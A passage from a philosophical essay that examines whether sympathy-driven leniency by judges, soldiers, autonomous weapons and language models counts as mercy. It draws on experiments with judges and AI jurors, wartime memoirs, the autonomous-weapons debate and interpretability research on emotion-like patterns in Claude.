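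Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making*, gave the war-crimes appeal to 91 students from elite American law schools. The precedent strongly influenced the students and the general's character did not, the opposite of the result with judges. Perhaps students treat the appeal as an exam question because they spend their time learning to apply cases to facts, while judges have learned to ask first who ought to win. Spamann and Klöhn conclude that students cannot stand in for judges in experiments on legal reasoning. Holste and Spamann (2025), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, go further and argue that we are likely to learn much about real courts only from fairly realistic experiments, particularly those with real judges.

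### Sympathy in the eyes of the law

*Heart Versus Head* (Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie 2015) reports a series of experiments on whether judges put aside their feelings about the parties, as their oaths require. In one experiment, a foreigner had pasted a false American visa into his own genuine passport, and judges had to decide whether this counted as forging an identification card, which is a question about the meaning of a statute. Some judges read that the man had come to earn money for his gravely ill daughter's treatment, and others read that a drug cartel had sent him to kill someone. The second group was more likely to call the pasted visa a forgery.

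What the man planned to do in America doesn't change what the word "forge" means, so something other than the statute affected the rulings. It may have been pity for the father or disgust at the killer. But a judge could also have reasoned without emotion that the killer was dangerous and that a conviction would keep him locked up. That would still misuse the statute, but emotion would not be the cause.

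Courts have traditionally been more relaxed about jurors' feelings. Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie quote an 1897 ruling about a lawyer who had wept in court: "Tears have always been considered legitimate arguments before a jury." The Supreme Court has been more careful in death-penalty cases, where American jurors often decide the sentence as well as the verdict.

The US Supreme Court's best-known statement on the subject is *California v. Brown* (1987). Albert Brown had raped and murdered a fifteen-year-old girl. At the hearing on whether to sentence him to death, his family described him as peaceful, a psychiatrist explained the killing by shame and fear, and Brown asked the jury for mercy. The trial judge told the jurors not to be swayed by "mere sentiment, conjecture, sympathy, passion, prejudice, public opinion or public feeling". California's supreme court thought this instruction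 might have stopped them from giving the evidence in Brown's favour the weight the Constitution requires.

The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. Chief Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that a sensible juror would take "mere" to apply to everything on the list, and would ignore only sympathy with no basis in the evidence. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor agreed, and wrote that the sentence should be a "reasoned moral response" to the defendant's background, character and crime, rather than mere sympathy or emotion. In dissent, Justice William Brennan argued that jurors would think the judge had forbidden all sympathy. Justice Harry Blackmun, also dissenting, valued the jury's power to respond to a defendant with mercy.

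O'Connor's phrase leaves room for feeling, though it sounds like the principled-judgment account of mercy. A juror moved by Brown's shame may be responding to something in his character that really counts in his favour, much as Sverdlik's compassionate helper responds to the fact that makes helping right. Rehnquist and O'Connor objected to sympathy unconnected to any such fact. Such sympathy would favour the defendant with the better lawyer or the kinder face.

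Their distinction also helps with Horvat's case. His regret had no bearing on whether he had aided a crime, so a judge who let it influence the appeal was biased. At a sentencing hearing, his regret would have been a proper consideration, and a judge who responded to it might have been taking a step towards mercy. Whether a favourable response is bias or mercy can therefore depend on both what caused it and what the judge is deciding.

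### GPT-4o as an appeal judge

In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago gave the war-crimes appeal to GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024. Several generations of newer models have since replaced GPT-4o, so the result is dated, but no other experiment compares a model so directly with Spamann and Klöhn's judges.

GPT-4o's rulings depended strongly on the precedent and not on whether the general was likeable. The students showed a similar pattern, and the judges showed the opposite. According to Tech.co's news report *Study*, GPT-4o followed the law in more than 90 per cent of its rulings and the students in 85 per cent. These samples are not comparable, however, because running one model many times is more like asking one judge the same question repeatedly than polling many judges.

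A decision can also follow the precedent and still get the law wrong. Three of the judges who upheld Horvat's conviction had received the precedent that favoured him. Two of them made the respectable argument that its remark about specific direction was dicta, meaning it was not necessary to the earlier decision and so does not bind later courts. A model that nearly always sides with whichever precedent it receives is consistent, but it may be giving a passing remark too much authority.

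Posner and Saran then tried to get GPT-4o to rule as the judges had. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a blog post that another language model drafted and they lightly edited, describes some of the attempts. They asked GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and they explicitly told it to take sympathy into account. It sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. Posner and Saran reported "little success" with such prompts in the January 2025 version of their paper, and no success in the revised version.

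A few failed prompts are not enough to support the blog post's conclusion that this formalism is "deeply embedded" in the model's architecture. Posner later offered a more plausible explanation in an April 2026 lecture, described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones*. He said that models learn the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning in judges' published opinions. Judges rarely write that they liked a defendant, and those in the experiment almost never mentioned the general's character. A model that learned about judging from such opinions would learn to leave sympathy out, whether or not sympathy affects judges' decisions.

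Posner also warned that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision. The warning is fair, but here it applies more clearly to the judges. GPT-4o's stated reasons treated the general's character as irrelevant, and it had no effect on the model's rulings. The judges gave much the same kind of reasons, but their rulings depended heavily on the general's character.

### Is the formalist a worse judge?

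Although GPT-4o followed the law more closely, Posner and Saran do not consider it the better judge. They write that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength" (quoted by Norton and Rapoport in *Cyber-U*), because human judges can depart from a rule when following it would have bad moral or social results. They also argue that GPT-4o must be a worse judge than the professionals, since it ruled much as the students did and students are not better judges than professionals. Posner made this point in a lecture by asking, "Would you want law students to be judges?"

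Judges can be better than students overall and still be worse in one respect, just as experienced drivers are better than learners but may be more inclined to speed, so the comparison with students is weaker than it looks. The argument about bad results is more serious, because Aristotle defended equity on similar grounds and any system of clemency depends on it. But it doesn't fit this appeal. If 27 years was too harsh for supplying an army, it was too harsh for both generals. A judge who wanted to avoid that result would have freed Vuković as readily as Horvat, so the judges who treated the two men differently were not correcting a bad rule.

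Real judges also don't always depart from rules they dislike. Cynthia Norton, a bankruptcy judge, tells Nancy Rapoport in the same article that she will "hold my nose and do it" if the law and the evidence compel her to create a bad precedent. She may explain in a footnote why she dislikes the result, or urge a higher court to reconsider. She follows the rule and appeals to someone with the power to change it, much as officials do when they recommend a prisoner for clemency.

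Of cases that could go either way, Posner said in the lecture, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." His reason for wanting human judges concerns who answers for a decision, not their compassion, and it would apply equally to a judge who felt nothing for either side.

Posner and Saran have since tested a newer model, GPT-5, on the car-accident case that Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry*, their paper, *Silicon Formalism*, varied how sympathetic the parties were, where the accident happened, and whether the law set a precise rule or a looser standard. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, so sympathy cannot have changed its rulings. Posner said in his lecture that the human judges in a similar test had been inconsistent and had sometimes made mistakes.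 But Klerman and Spamann had found no effect of sympathy on their judges either. In this case, GPT-5 applied the law more reliably than the judges, but there is no sign that it responded differently to sympathetic parties.

Models of the same generation do respond to some things that people find moving. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) asked five models, including two versions of ChatGPT 5, to rate the moral character of a student who lends her iPad to a classmate. The models rated her between half a point and almost two points higher on a nine-point scale if the classmate broke the iPad, although being a victim is no evidence of good character. The difference was half a point in the human study that Liu used for comparison. Liu ran each prompt only about ten times, so the models' result is rough. It also concerns sympathy for victims, which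 in a criminal court is more likely to count against an offender than for him.

### Simulated jurors

In the experiments with GPT-4o and GPT-5, the models decided points of law. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter* (2026), Cho-Ying Wu, a researcher at Bosch, had twenty models act as jurors and consider defendants' pleas. Wu used GPT-5.4 to write 500 criminal cases with disputable convictions, and a practising lawyer checked them. In one, a woman has killed her partner with a kitchen knife during a fight. She tells the jury that he had been threatening her for weeks, that he came at her with a bottle, and that she is sorry beyond words. Each model played twelve jurors with different backgrounds and political views. It chose a verdict for each juror from a list of charges, once with the defendant's statement and once without it. Wu compared the severity of the two verdicts on a scale from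 0, for not guilty, to 15.

The statements usually made no difference, with 68 to 86 per cent of verdicts staying the same, depending on the model. When verdicts changed, they more often became harsher. On average, the statements reduced severity for five of the models and increased it for the other fifteen. Gemini 3 Flash moved furthest towards leniency, with milder verdicts in 15 per cent of cases and harsher ones in 5 per cent. Qwen3 moved furthest the other way, with 11 per cent milder and 19 per cent harsher. Even for these two, the average shift was little more than half a point. Some of the changes may be chance, since a model can answer the same question differently when asked again.

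Wu also had the lawyer rate each statement for remorse and emotional appeal. A stronger emotional appeal went with milder verdicts for a modest majority of the models, but with harsher ones for some others, such as Claude Haiku 4.5. Remorse went with milder verdicts for the DeepSeek and Gemini models and some of OpenAI's, and with harsher ones for Grok and a few other OpenAI models. Remorse made no clear difference for about half the models. Wu's further analysis suggests that the two qualities work best together. For eight of the twenty models, a statement that was both emotional and remorseful was significantly associated with leniency, whereas either quality alone often went with harsher verdicts.

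The harsher verdicts make sense because jurors were deciding what the defendant was guilty of, and a defendant who says she is sorry has more or less admitted that she did it. Some of the models' explanations for harsher verdicts make this point, noting that the defendant was regretful but "did admit" the act. Tasioulas counts sincere repentance as a reason to punish someone less than she deserves, which presupposes that she is guilty. So a model that treats remorse as evidence of guilt is not necessarily unmerciful. It may be correctly answering the question about guilt, which did not cover what sentence a remorseful killer should get.

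People reacted in much the same way. Wu gave 25 of the cases to twelve Americans without legal training. They kept their original verdict 70 per cent of the time, made it milder 13 per cent of the time and harsher 17 per cent of the time. Emotional appeals tended to make their verdicts milder, and remorse tended to make them harsher. Those who became harsher mostly said they had taken remorse as a sign of guilt, and a few thought the defendant was putting on a performance. Those who became milder mostly said the statement had made them see a valid defence, and some added that they had empathised with the defendant. Twelve people are too few to represent the public, and they were reading a text, so they could not judge the defendant's face or voice.

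The strongest influence on the models was whether juror and defendant were alike. Wu scored each juror's politics and each defendant's likely appeal to conservatives or liberals, then combined the scores into a measure of fit. For most models, the statement helped more when the fit was closer, and it never did significant harm. In explaining a verdict, one of GPT-5 Mini's simulated jurors said "As a mother I feel deep compassion" and called the defendant's fear for her baby credible. Another trusted a defendant as a fellow father and small-business owner.

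Aquinas would have recognised the pattern in human beings, since he thought we grieve at other people's misery partly because the same thing could happen to us. A mother on a real jury may understand another mother's panic better than anyone else in the room, and may be right to believe her. But Wu gave each case two possible defendants with different backgrounds, and kept the alleged crime and the evidence the same. For nearly all the models, jurors tended to be easier on the defendant whose background suited their politics, even when the defendant made no statement. Those jurors could not have been responding to panic or remorse, because the defendant had not expressed any, so their leniency is hard to describe as anything but bias.

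The model's words about compassion are poor evidence of why it reached its verdict. It had been told to play a mother, and Wu's procedure made it choose again whenever its verdict and stated reasons did not match, which guaranteed some agreement between them. Wu's instructions also asked the models to pay special attention to the defendant's speech and told them that their assigned background might affect their decision. GPT-4o had dismissed sympathy even when Posner and Saran told it not to, and the smaller GPT-4o Mini changed its verdicts less often than any other model in Wu's test. Most of the newer models changed theirs more readily when they had a character to play. This makes it hard to infer how they would treat the same defendants without one.

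## The soldier who holds his fire and the autonomous weapon

A soldier with an enemy in his sights is freer to be lenient than the judges in those experiments. His commander may want him to fire, but the laws of war do not oblige him to kill anyone, and no higher court reviews his decision not to fire.

The laws of war protect civilians, prisoners and enemies too badly wounded to fight. The political philosopher Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), insists that soldiers who refrain from killing civilians are acting justly, not kindly. If he is right, a soldier who spares someone shows mercy only if he could lawfully have killed them.

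### An officer lights a cigarette

Emilio Lussu, later a socialist leader and anti-fascist exile, was a lieutenant in the Italian army during the First World War. One night he and a corporal crept to a position overlooking Austrian trenches that the Italians had attacked many times without success. In the morning he watched the Austrians drinking coffee and was amazed to see men there at all. A young officer appeared, and Lussu took aim. Then the officer lit a cigarette, and Lussu wanted one too. The cigarette, he wrote, "formed an invisible link between us".

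Lussu had perfect cover and time to think. He believed the war was a hard necessity and that he had a duty to fire. But he thought leading a hundred men against another hundred was different from picking out one man and killing him, which seemed to him murder. He told the corporal he would not fire on a man alone like that and asked whether the corporal would, and the corporal said he wouldn't either.

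According to Lunzer's *Il memoriale del grande Capitano*, Lussu wrote his memoir in 1936 and 1937 while recovering in a Swiss sanatorium. His reasoning may therefore be tidier in the memoir than it was that morning, twenty years earlier.

Walzer compares the story with four others. Wilfred Owen's company did not shoot a German who came running with his head down, because "he looked too funny". George Orwell spared a man holding up his trousers as he ran. At Anzio in the Second World War, Raleigh Trevelyan saw a German wandering in the sunrise, enjoying the spring as Trevelyan's own men had been, and told a soldier to "just scare him away". Robert Graves disliked the idea of shooting a man in his bath, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who killed the man.

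None of these enemies was visibly suffering, except perhaps Owen's frightened runner, whom the soldiers found comical, so "compassion" describes these cases badly. Lussu's experience is closer to what Hume called sympathy. When Lussu saw the officer smoking, the thought of the man's pleasure made him crave a cigarette too. A defender of the compassion account can count this as "a like feeling", since it made Lussu see the officer as someone whose life mattered.

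The case is harder for the principled-judgment account. Walzer calls the refusals "more passionate than principled decisions". He likens them to acts that go beyond duty, although these soldiers did less than the rules permitted rather than more than morality required. Lussu thought he had a duty to fire, and his distinction between fighting and killing one man is doubtful, because snipers kill one man at a time. If mercy is a correct response to reasons for leniency, perhaps Lussu made a mistake. Trevelyan's sergeant thought his officer had made one, because the German's friends would now learn where the British trenches were.

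A better reason not to shoot was that the Austrian was no threat at that moment, and killing him would probably have gained the Italians very little. Someone who felt nothing could have considered that, but Lussu might not have stopped to think if he had not wanted a cigarette.

### The girl with the goats

Paul Scharre served as a US Army Ranger and later led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. In *Army of None*, he writes that his sniper team was hiding on a mountain near Afghanistan's border with Pakistan in the spring of 2004 when a farmer noticed them. A girl of five or six then came up from the village with two goats and walked a long, slow loop around the team, often glancing at them. The soldiers heard chirping and thought she was whistling to the goats, but later realised it came from a radio. Soon after she left, Taliban fighters arrived. The team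 fought them off, but the gunfire drew a hostile crowd of villagers and the soldiers had to call for evacuation.

Back at their safe house, the soldiers discussed what they should have done differently. Scharre says that the laws of war set no minimum age for combatants, so they could lawfully have shot the girl for spotting for the enemy. Nobody suggested it, and he writes that nobody needed to cite the law or "appeal to empathy", because they all knew that shooting her would have been wrong. He gave the same account in a 2019 lecture (Stanford News, 2019).

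Lussu took aim and then relented, which is the change of mind Perry thinks mercy requires. Scharre's team never intended to harm the girl, so on Perry's view they did not show her mercy. Markosian's committee of moral saints would agree, but for a different reason. They think shooting her was never an option for the soldiers, even if the law allowed it.

Scharre doesn't say that pity moved anyone, though he does call the notion of shooting a child "horrifying". Perhaps compassion had, years earlier, made these soldiers into people who would not consider it. But on the mountain they behaved much as people with a fixed rule would have.

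### Compassion as a check on killing

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Human Rights Watch has campaigned against such weapons since 2012. In a press release carried by Common Dreams (2012), it warned that they would "undermine non-legal checks on the killing of civilians", and it named human compassion as one of those checks.

*A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, makes the argument more fully. It argues that people have felt pain themselves, so they try not to inflict it needlessly on others. The resulting resistance to killing protects human life "beyond the minimum requirements of the law". A machine would lack this resistance because it has never suffered and cannot understand suffering. Human Rights Watch accepts that a machine would not lash out in fear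 or anger. It also accepts that the right to life does not require compassion as such, but it thinks compassion helps police officers and soldiers keep their use of force proportionate.

The report also argues that even a weapon that never made an error would violate the dignity of the people it killed, because it could not understand the value of a life. This objection does not depend on how many people die.

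The dispute has since become more urgent. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), a Defense Department memo of January 2026 apparently dropped the requirement that operators of autonomous weapons be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch wants a treaty to keep such weapons under meaningful human control. But a person in control can use the weapon cruelly as well as mercifully, so the compassion argument also has to show that human feelings do more good than harm.

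### Arkin's machine without fear

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks human soldiers may do more harm than autonomous weapons. He wrote that "simply being human is the weakest point in the kill chain", a military term for the steps from finding a target to destroying it. The US Army partly funded his research.

In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin points out that a frightened soldier who is unsure whether a figure is armed may shoot to stay alive. A robot has no life to protect, and its army can accept losing it, so it can wait. He calls this a "first-do-no-harm" strategy. A robot also won't avenge dead friends. It need not share the human tendency under stress to fit new information to existing beliefs, which some people blame for the American warship Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Arkin's designs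 would build the laws of war into the robot and require two-key permission to change them, so that a commander could not simply order a massacre.

His prototype had run only in simulation. He expected robots to follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, but only in narrow situations and "not soon and not easily". He supported a moratorium on deployment until the technology met international standards.

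Arkin lists several explanations for war crimes. Some, such as a wish for revenge after heavy losses and pleasure in the power of killing, depend on feelings a machine would not have. Others would apply to robots too, including unclear orders, the lack of a clearly defined enemy, and pressure for a high body count. An army under that pressure might set looser rules for its robots.

Arkin's reply also does not address either soldier's case. He promises better compliance with the law, but the law allowed Lussu to kill the Austrian and, as Scharre reads it, allowed Scharre's team to kill the girl. A robot that followed the law perfectly and attacked every lawful target would have killed both. Human Rights Watch can fairly say that compassion sometimes prevents such killings.

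### How often feeling restrains and how often it inflames

Human Rights Watch's main evidence for a resistance to killing comes from a retired Army Ranger who studied combat and wrote that many soldiers "will die before they can overcome it". Walzer mentions S. L. A. Marshall's similar finding that most American front-line soldiers in the Second World War never fired their guns. But Marshall's soldiers could rarely say why they had not fired, and some may have been hiding rather than trying to spare anyone.

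The law professor Heller gives the fullest answer in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). He cites figures from Vietnam to argue that nearly 90 per cent of soldiers will kill in combat when the law allows it, because of their training and their instinct for self-preservation. In his source, however, 90 per cent is only the share who shot at the enemy. The figure suggests that training can overcome most of their resistance to killing, but we can learn little from it about how often soldiers spare people. A soldier who shoots back at one enemy may still spare another he finds bathing. None of the five soldiers in Walzer's stories habitually held his fire.

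Heller also argues that compassion cannot prevent deaths from misidentification, the most common kind of civilian death. He cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another that it caused half of those in Afghanistan. A soldier who mistakes a farmer for a fighter may feel no pity for him, or may feel some and fire anyway. Much modern killing also happens at a distance. A crew that launches a rocket at a target fifty miles away never sees the people there, so replacing that crew with a machine would remove very little compassion.

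Heller is less convincing on deliberate killing. He cites twenty places where more than a thousand civilians a year were intentionally killed, and infers that soldiers fail to show compassion far more often than they show it. But massacres are often policy, and a government that wants one would not install Arkin's rules in its weapons. Its machines would carry out the order, whereas some of its soldiers might refuse. Heller thinks soldiers are much more likely to carry out such orders than to disobey them, and he is probably right, but even a few refusals would save some people.

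Nobody knows how many people soldiers have spared, because a spared man may never learn that anyone was watching him, whereas a massacre leaves bodies and sometimes a trial. The known cases come largely from soldiers who went on to write books. Orwell says that this kind of thing happens "all the time in wars", and Walzer admits that he doesn't know what evidence Orwell had. The evidence on misidentification gives Arkin the better case on civilians, provided that machines recognise them more reliably than soldiers do. For lawful targets the only evidence is stories, and in two of Walzer's five a sergeant either killed the man or would have done.

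### What each side has to prove

The debate mixes the claim that compassion makes soldiers more likely to spare people with the claim that sparing someone without compassion isn't mercy. Evidence could show the first to be false, but no casualty figures could settle the second.

Even if a machine feels no compassion and therefore cannot show mercy, it can still spare people. A landmine that fails to explode spares whoever stepped on it, and a weapon programmed to hold its fire in certain circumstances can do so every time.

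To defend its view that compassion is a check on killing, Human Rights Watch needs only a strong form of the empirical claim, that losing soldiers' compassion would cause more deaths than losing their fear and anger would prevent. It doesn't need the claim about what mercy is, because the girl on the mountain would be alive whether or not the decision to spare her counted as mercy. Arkin needs the opposite empirical result and can concede that his robots are never merciful. Heller quotes George Lucas, who writes on military ethics, as saying that we don't need unmanned systems to be ethical or humane, only safe, reliable and lawful.

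The objection about dignity does not depend on either claim. It concerns what the killer must understand about the person killed, so it would still apply if compassion had never saved anybody. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow similarly argues that the case for letting machines choose targets in some restricted settings is stronger than critics have acknowledged, but still objects that machine killing fails to respect the enemy's humanity.

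Christof Heyns comes closest to needing the conceptual claim that mercy requires feeling. He wrote an influential report on these weapons in 2013 as a UN special rapporteur, and he thought that the worst thing about being killed by a machine was losing the hope of "some kind of mercy or reprieve". But a machine instructed to spare anyone who drops his rifle does leave hope of a reprieve. It removes the hope of mercy only if leniency that follows a rule, without feeling, cannot be mercy. Most people it targeted would presumably be satisfied with a reprieve. Heller cites another philosopher, Birnbacher, who asks whether a terror bombing is any less cruel because the commander could in principle have shown mercy, if there was never any real chance that he would.

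### "Never fire on a child"

Scharre says that a machine instructed to kill lawful combatants would have attacked the girl. That is a good argument against those instructions, but an army can give its weapons stricter rules than the law requires. A weapon with the rule "never fire on a child" would have held its fire, as Scharre's team did, as long as it recognised her as a child. Heller argues that when an autonomous weapon kills, the people who set its targets have made the decision. By the same reasoning, the people who wrote this rule would have spared the girl, much as a president can spare a whole category of prisoners. They might have written it out of compassion for children they would never meet.

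The rule would be less reliable elsewhere. A weapon might be unable to tell a tall fourteen-year-old from a man at seven hundred yards. If a child were carrying a bomb towards a crowded clinic, the rule would forbid firing, while a soldier might agonise and then fire. Enemy commanders who learned of the rule would also have more reason to use children as scouts. Soldiers' reluctance to shoot children already gives them some reason, which may be why the Taliban had a small girl on that mountain, but they could depend on a machine's rule completely. The rule also doesn't cover what to do instead of firing. The soldiers had other options, such as moving away or taking her radio, and those were what they needed to discuss afterwards.

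A rule for Lussu's case is much harder to write. "Never fire on a man who is smoking" would have saved the Austrian, but it would also have protected every enemy who lit a cigarette. The cigarette mattered to Lussu because it showed him a man who was not fighting at that moment. People have tried to turn that thought into a rule. Under the code that Francis Lieber drafted for the Union Army in the American Civil War, soldiers were not to fire on outposts and sentinels "except to drive them in", which is nearly what Trevelyan told his men to do at Anzio. Walzer says that such arrangements never last, because they favour the larger and better-equipped army and the weaker side refuses to accept them.

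Heller thinks mercy to enemy soldiers is harmless only while it is rare. Lussu's decision depended on one man's mood on one morning, so it set no pattern that the Austrians could exploit. But an army might have thousands of copies of a weapon, all with the same disposition to spare people, and an enemy could exploit that. The designers could keep leniency rare by making the weapon spare one lawful target in a hundred at random, but few people would call that mercy.

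Arkin suggests that a robot could learn from its mistakes. IEET's *Could Artificial Morals and Emotions Make Robots Safer?* objects that few battlefield situations are identical, so a literal-minded robot might commit many atrocities before it had enough examples to learn from. Scharre's example of an unforeseen situation is a false alarm in 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would be far larger, and ground radar showed nothing. He put the odds of a real attack at even and told his superiors, correctly, that the system was malfunctioning. A machine programmed to pass on every alarm would have reported an attack.

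Petrov's reasons had nothing to do with compassion, although he knew how many people might die. His case shows why judgment matters when rules are not enough, and someone without feelings might have judged as he did. Lussu needed more than judgment, because nothing had gone wrong and there was no alarm to make him reconsider. A feeling made him stop while he was doing what snipers do.

In an October 2025 interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Scharre says that soldiers can act on vague guidance, such as to defend themselves without starting a war. He doubts that AI systems will understand the consequences of their actions in the same way, but adds, "Maybe they will." His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, suggests that language models can learn to be flexibly cautious and can take account of what is at stake. An army could tell such a model to spare people whenever killing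 them would achieve little, and let it decide when that was so. The model might then spare the Austrian while he smoked, even though it had never wanted a cigarette itself.

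## A language model that is lenient: does its leniency count as mercy?

If someone asked that model why it had spared the Austrian, it might say that seeing him smoke had moved it. Language models already write sentences like this. When GPT-5 Mini played jurors for Wu, one juror believed a defendant who feared for her baby and began its explanation, "As a mother I feel deep compassion". GPT-5 Mini is not a mother, so at least part of that explanation is false, whether or not machines can have emotions.

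### What "as a mother" is evidence of

GPT-5 Mini wrote the sentence while playing a mother whose profile Wu had given it. GPT-4o Mini, playing a juror, wrote that a defendant's privileged position and manner did not "evoke the same level of sympathy". Nobody would take that as a description of GPT-4o Mini's own emotions, and the mother's compassion should not be taken as a description of GPT-5 Mini's.

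*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), a philosophical paper on emotion in language models, cites an argument by Boisseau that goes further. Boisseau argues that an imitator must have behaviour of its own besides the imitation. He thinks a language model has none, so it isn't imitating anybody, and its outputs are imitations that people make by using it. On this view, the compassionate mother is an imitation Wu made with GPT-5 Mini. We can ask what an actress who plays a weeping juror feels when she goes home, but there may be nothing comparable to ask about the model.

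The sentence is still evidence that GPT-5 Mini can identify what compassion responds to. The model picked out of a long statement the fact that would move a woman like the one in the profile, and connected it with a milder verdict. This ability is close to recognising suffering, the first element in the definition by Strauss and colleagues. But under the truth serum of Markosian's Mercy Court, the juror could not say that sentence. It could say at most that the defendant's fear for her baby had changed the verdict, and someone would have to check even that.

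### Five years off a sentence, four times

Wu's jurors decided guilt, but a decision about punishment is a better test of mercy. Suppose the thief received ten years after all. After five, the law lets a reviewer release her for any reason or none, and nobody can appeal. This answers Perry's objection that higher courts constrain sentencing judges too closely for them to show mercy. The thief's prison record is clean, and her mother has a few months to live. The illness has no bearing on what the thief deserves, so releasing her because of it would not just be correcting her sentence.

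Suppose four reviewers get the same file, and all of them release her. The first is a judge who has already drafted a refusal. He reads a letter from the mother, is upset for the rest of the afternoon and tears up the draft. The second is a judge who starts with no view either way. She feels nothing in particular, but concludes that the thief's last months with her mother matter more than the rest of the punishment. The third is a language model, which writes two paragraphs of much the same reasoning and orders the release. The fourth is a spreadsheet formula that takes five years off the sentence of any prisoner with a clean record and a dying parent.

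| Reviewer | Compassion account | Principled-judgment account | Intention account | Reversal condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge who pities | Mercy | Mercy, if his pity responds to a good reason | Mercy | Met |
| Judge who only weighs reasons | Leniency only | Mercy | Mercy | Not met |
| Language model | Leniency only, on present evidence | Mercy, if it responds to the reason and not to surface cues | Mercy, if it has intentions | Not met in any clear sense |
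| Fixed formula | Leniency only | Not the formula's mercy, but perhaps its authors' | Not the formula's mercy, but perhaps its authors' | Not met |

The judge who pities passes every test, unless a better-written letter from a healthy mother would have upset him just as much. In that case his pity did not depend on the reason for leniency, and on the principled-judgment account he reached the right decision only by luck.

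The judge who weighs reasons is stipulated to feel no compassion, so the compassion account does not count her leniency as mercy. She also fails Perry's reversal condition, which requires the giver to have first been set on harshness, because she started with no view. She would have met it if she had come to work in a bad temper, meaning to refuse everyone. It is hard to accept that this would make the difference, for the same reason it was hard to deny that the moneylender showed mercy to the later borrowers.

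The formula doesn't aim at anything. If a typing error listed another prisoner as having a dying parent, the formula would release him too, and it would be working correctly. The people who wrote it may have wanted prisoners to be with their dying parents, in which case they showed mercy in the way a president can by publishing criteria. They may also have felt compassion for such prisoners in general, though they had never heard of the thief.

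In the language model's row, three of the four verdicts depend on disputed facts about the model, and the fourth depends on what counts as changing one's mind.

### Emotion-like patterns inside a model

In April 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published evidence that bears on the compassion account. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) reports internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are patterns of activity in the network that correspond to states such as curiosity, frustration or desperation. According to a critique, *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), the researchers identified 171 of them. The patterns followed the emotional tone of a conversation, and the model's behaviour changed when the researchers manipulated them.

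Anthropic's shorter account, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), suggests why a model might develop such patterns. Training pushes the model to act like a character with human traits, and to do this it may build internal machinery resembling parts of human psychology. In one example that comes close to compassion, a pattern associated with "loving" becomes active when a user writes that everything is terrible right now. The pattern becomes active before the model begins its sympathetic reply and stays active while it writes, so it does not simply reflect kind words already in the text.

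An experimenter could study mercy with the same method by looking for the "loving" pattern while the model reads the thief's file, suppressing it, and checking whether the model still releases him. If suppressing it made the model refuse, the release would have depended on something that functions partly as compassion does in a person. There is no such evidence for the mother's sentence in the jury experiment.

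Even a positive result would leave open whether the model felt anything. As *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* points out, the Anthropic researchers say that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning patterns of perception and behaviour like those of a person under the influence of an emotion, but they do not say that it feels them. The critique compares the findings with what emotions do in living creatures and examines what would have to be true of Claude for its functional emotions to do the same.

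*Functional Emotion Without Character* points out that a model can represent an emotion while attributing it to a user, a fictional character or a persona. Anthropic reports that the patterns become active when a text depicts characters who have the emotion. A "loving" pattern that appeared while the model read the thief's file might therefore represent the thief's love for her mother, or the reaction of the kind judge the model was playing.

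The experiments that manipulated the patterns do not remove this doubt, because a program needs emotion concepts to predict text. A novelist whose editor asks for an angry heroine in the next chapter will change the dialogue, but she need not be angry herself. The paper suggests looking for emotional structure that tracks the system's own history and circumstances, and that human writing about emotion in its training data cannot fully explain. But a model that starts every case afresh has very little history of its own.

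The paper also limits such findings to one model and one method. We can infer little about GPT-5 Mini, which a different company built, from results on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

On the compassion account, the model's decision therefore still counts only as leniency, because mercy requires an experience and nobody has shown that the model has one. This conclusion is less secure if compassion doesn't require bodily sensations, as Sverdlik says Nussbaum believes. Someone who goes further and thinks compassion requires no experience at all could accept a functional pattern as compassion, provided that it concerned the thief and made the difference to her sentence, but then the second judge might have compassion too.

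### The case against: moral zombies

The other two accounts do not require the model to feel anything, but they do require it to act for reasons or with intentions. The philosopher Carissa Véliz denies that algorithms can do either. In *Moral zombies* (2021), she starts from the zombies of the philosophy of mind, imaginary creatures that behave exactly as we do but have no experiences. She argues that algorithms are something like moral zombies, because they can benefit and harm people without experiencing anything.

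Suppose a robot offers to help anyone who is carrying something heavy. Véliz says that a person's struggle with her groceries is an instruction to the robot, not a reason, because the robot has no desires and no idea how it feels when your arms hurt. Similarly, if you ask a zombie that has never felt pain to get off your foot because it hurts, it is unclear whether your reason is what makes the zombie move. A machine's "values" are at most items on a list, perhaps with a number attached to each. On this view, the language model that released the thief differs from the spreadsheet only in having a longer and more obscure list.

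Véliz wrote in 2021 that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, only programme it one way or another. This part of her argument has dated, because people now argue with language models every day and get different answers as a result. She could reply that the argument is only more input, but to defend this she would have to say what being persuaded involves beyond taking in an argument and changing one's answer because of it.

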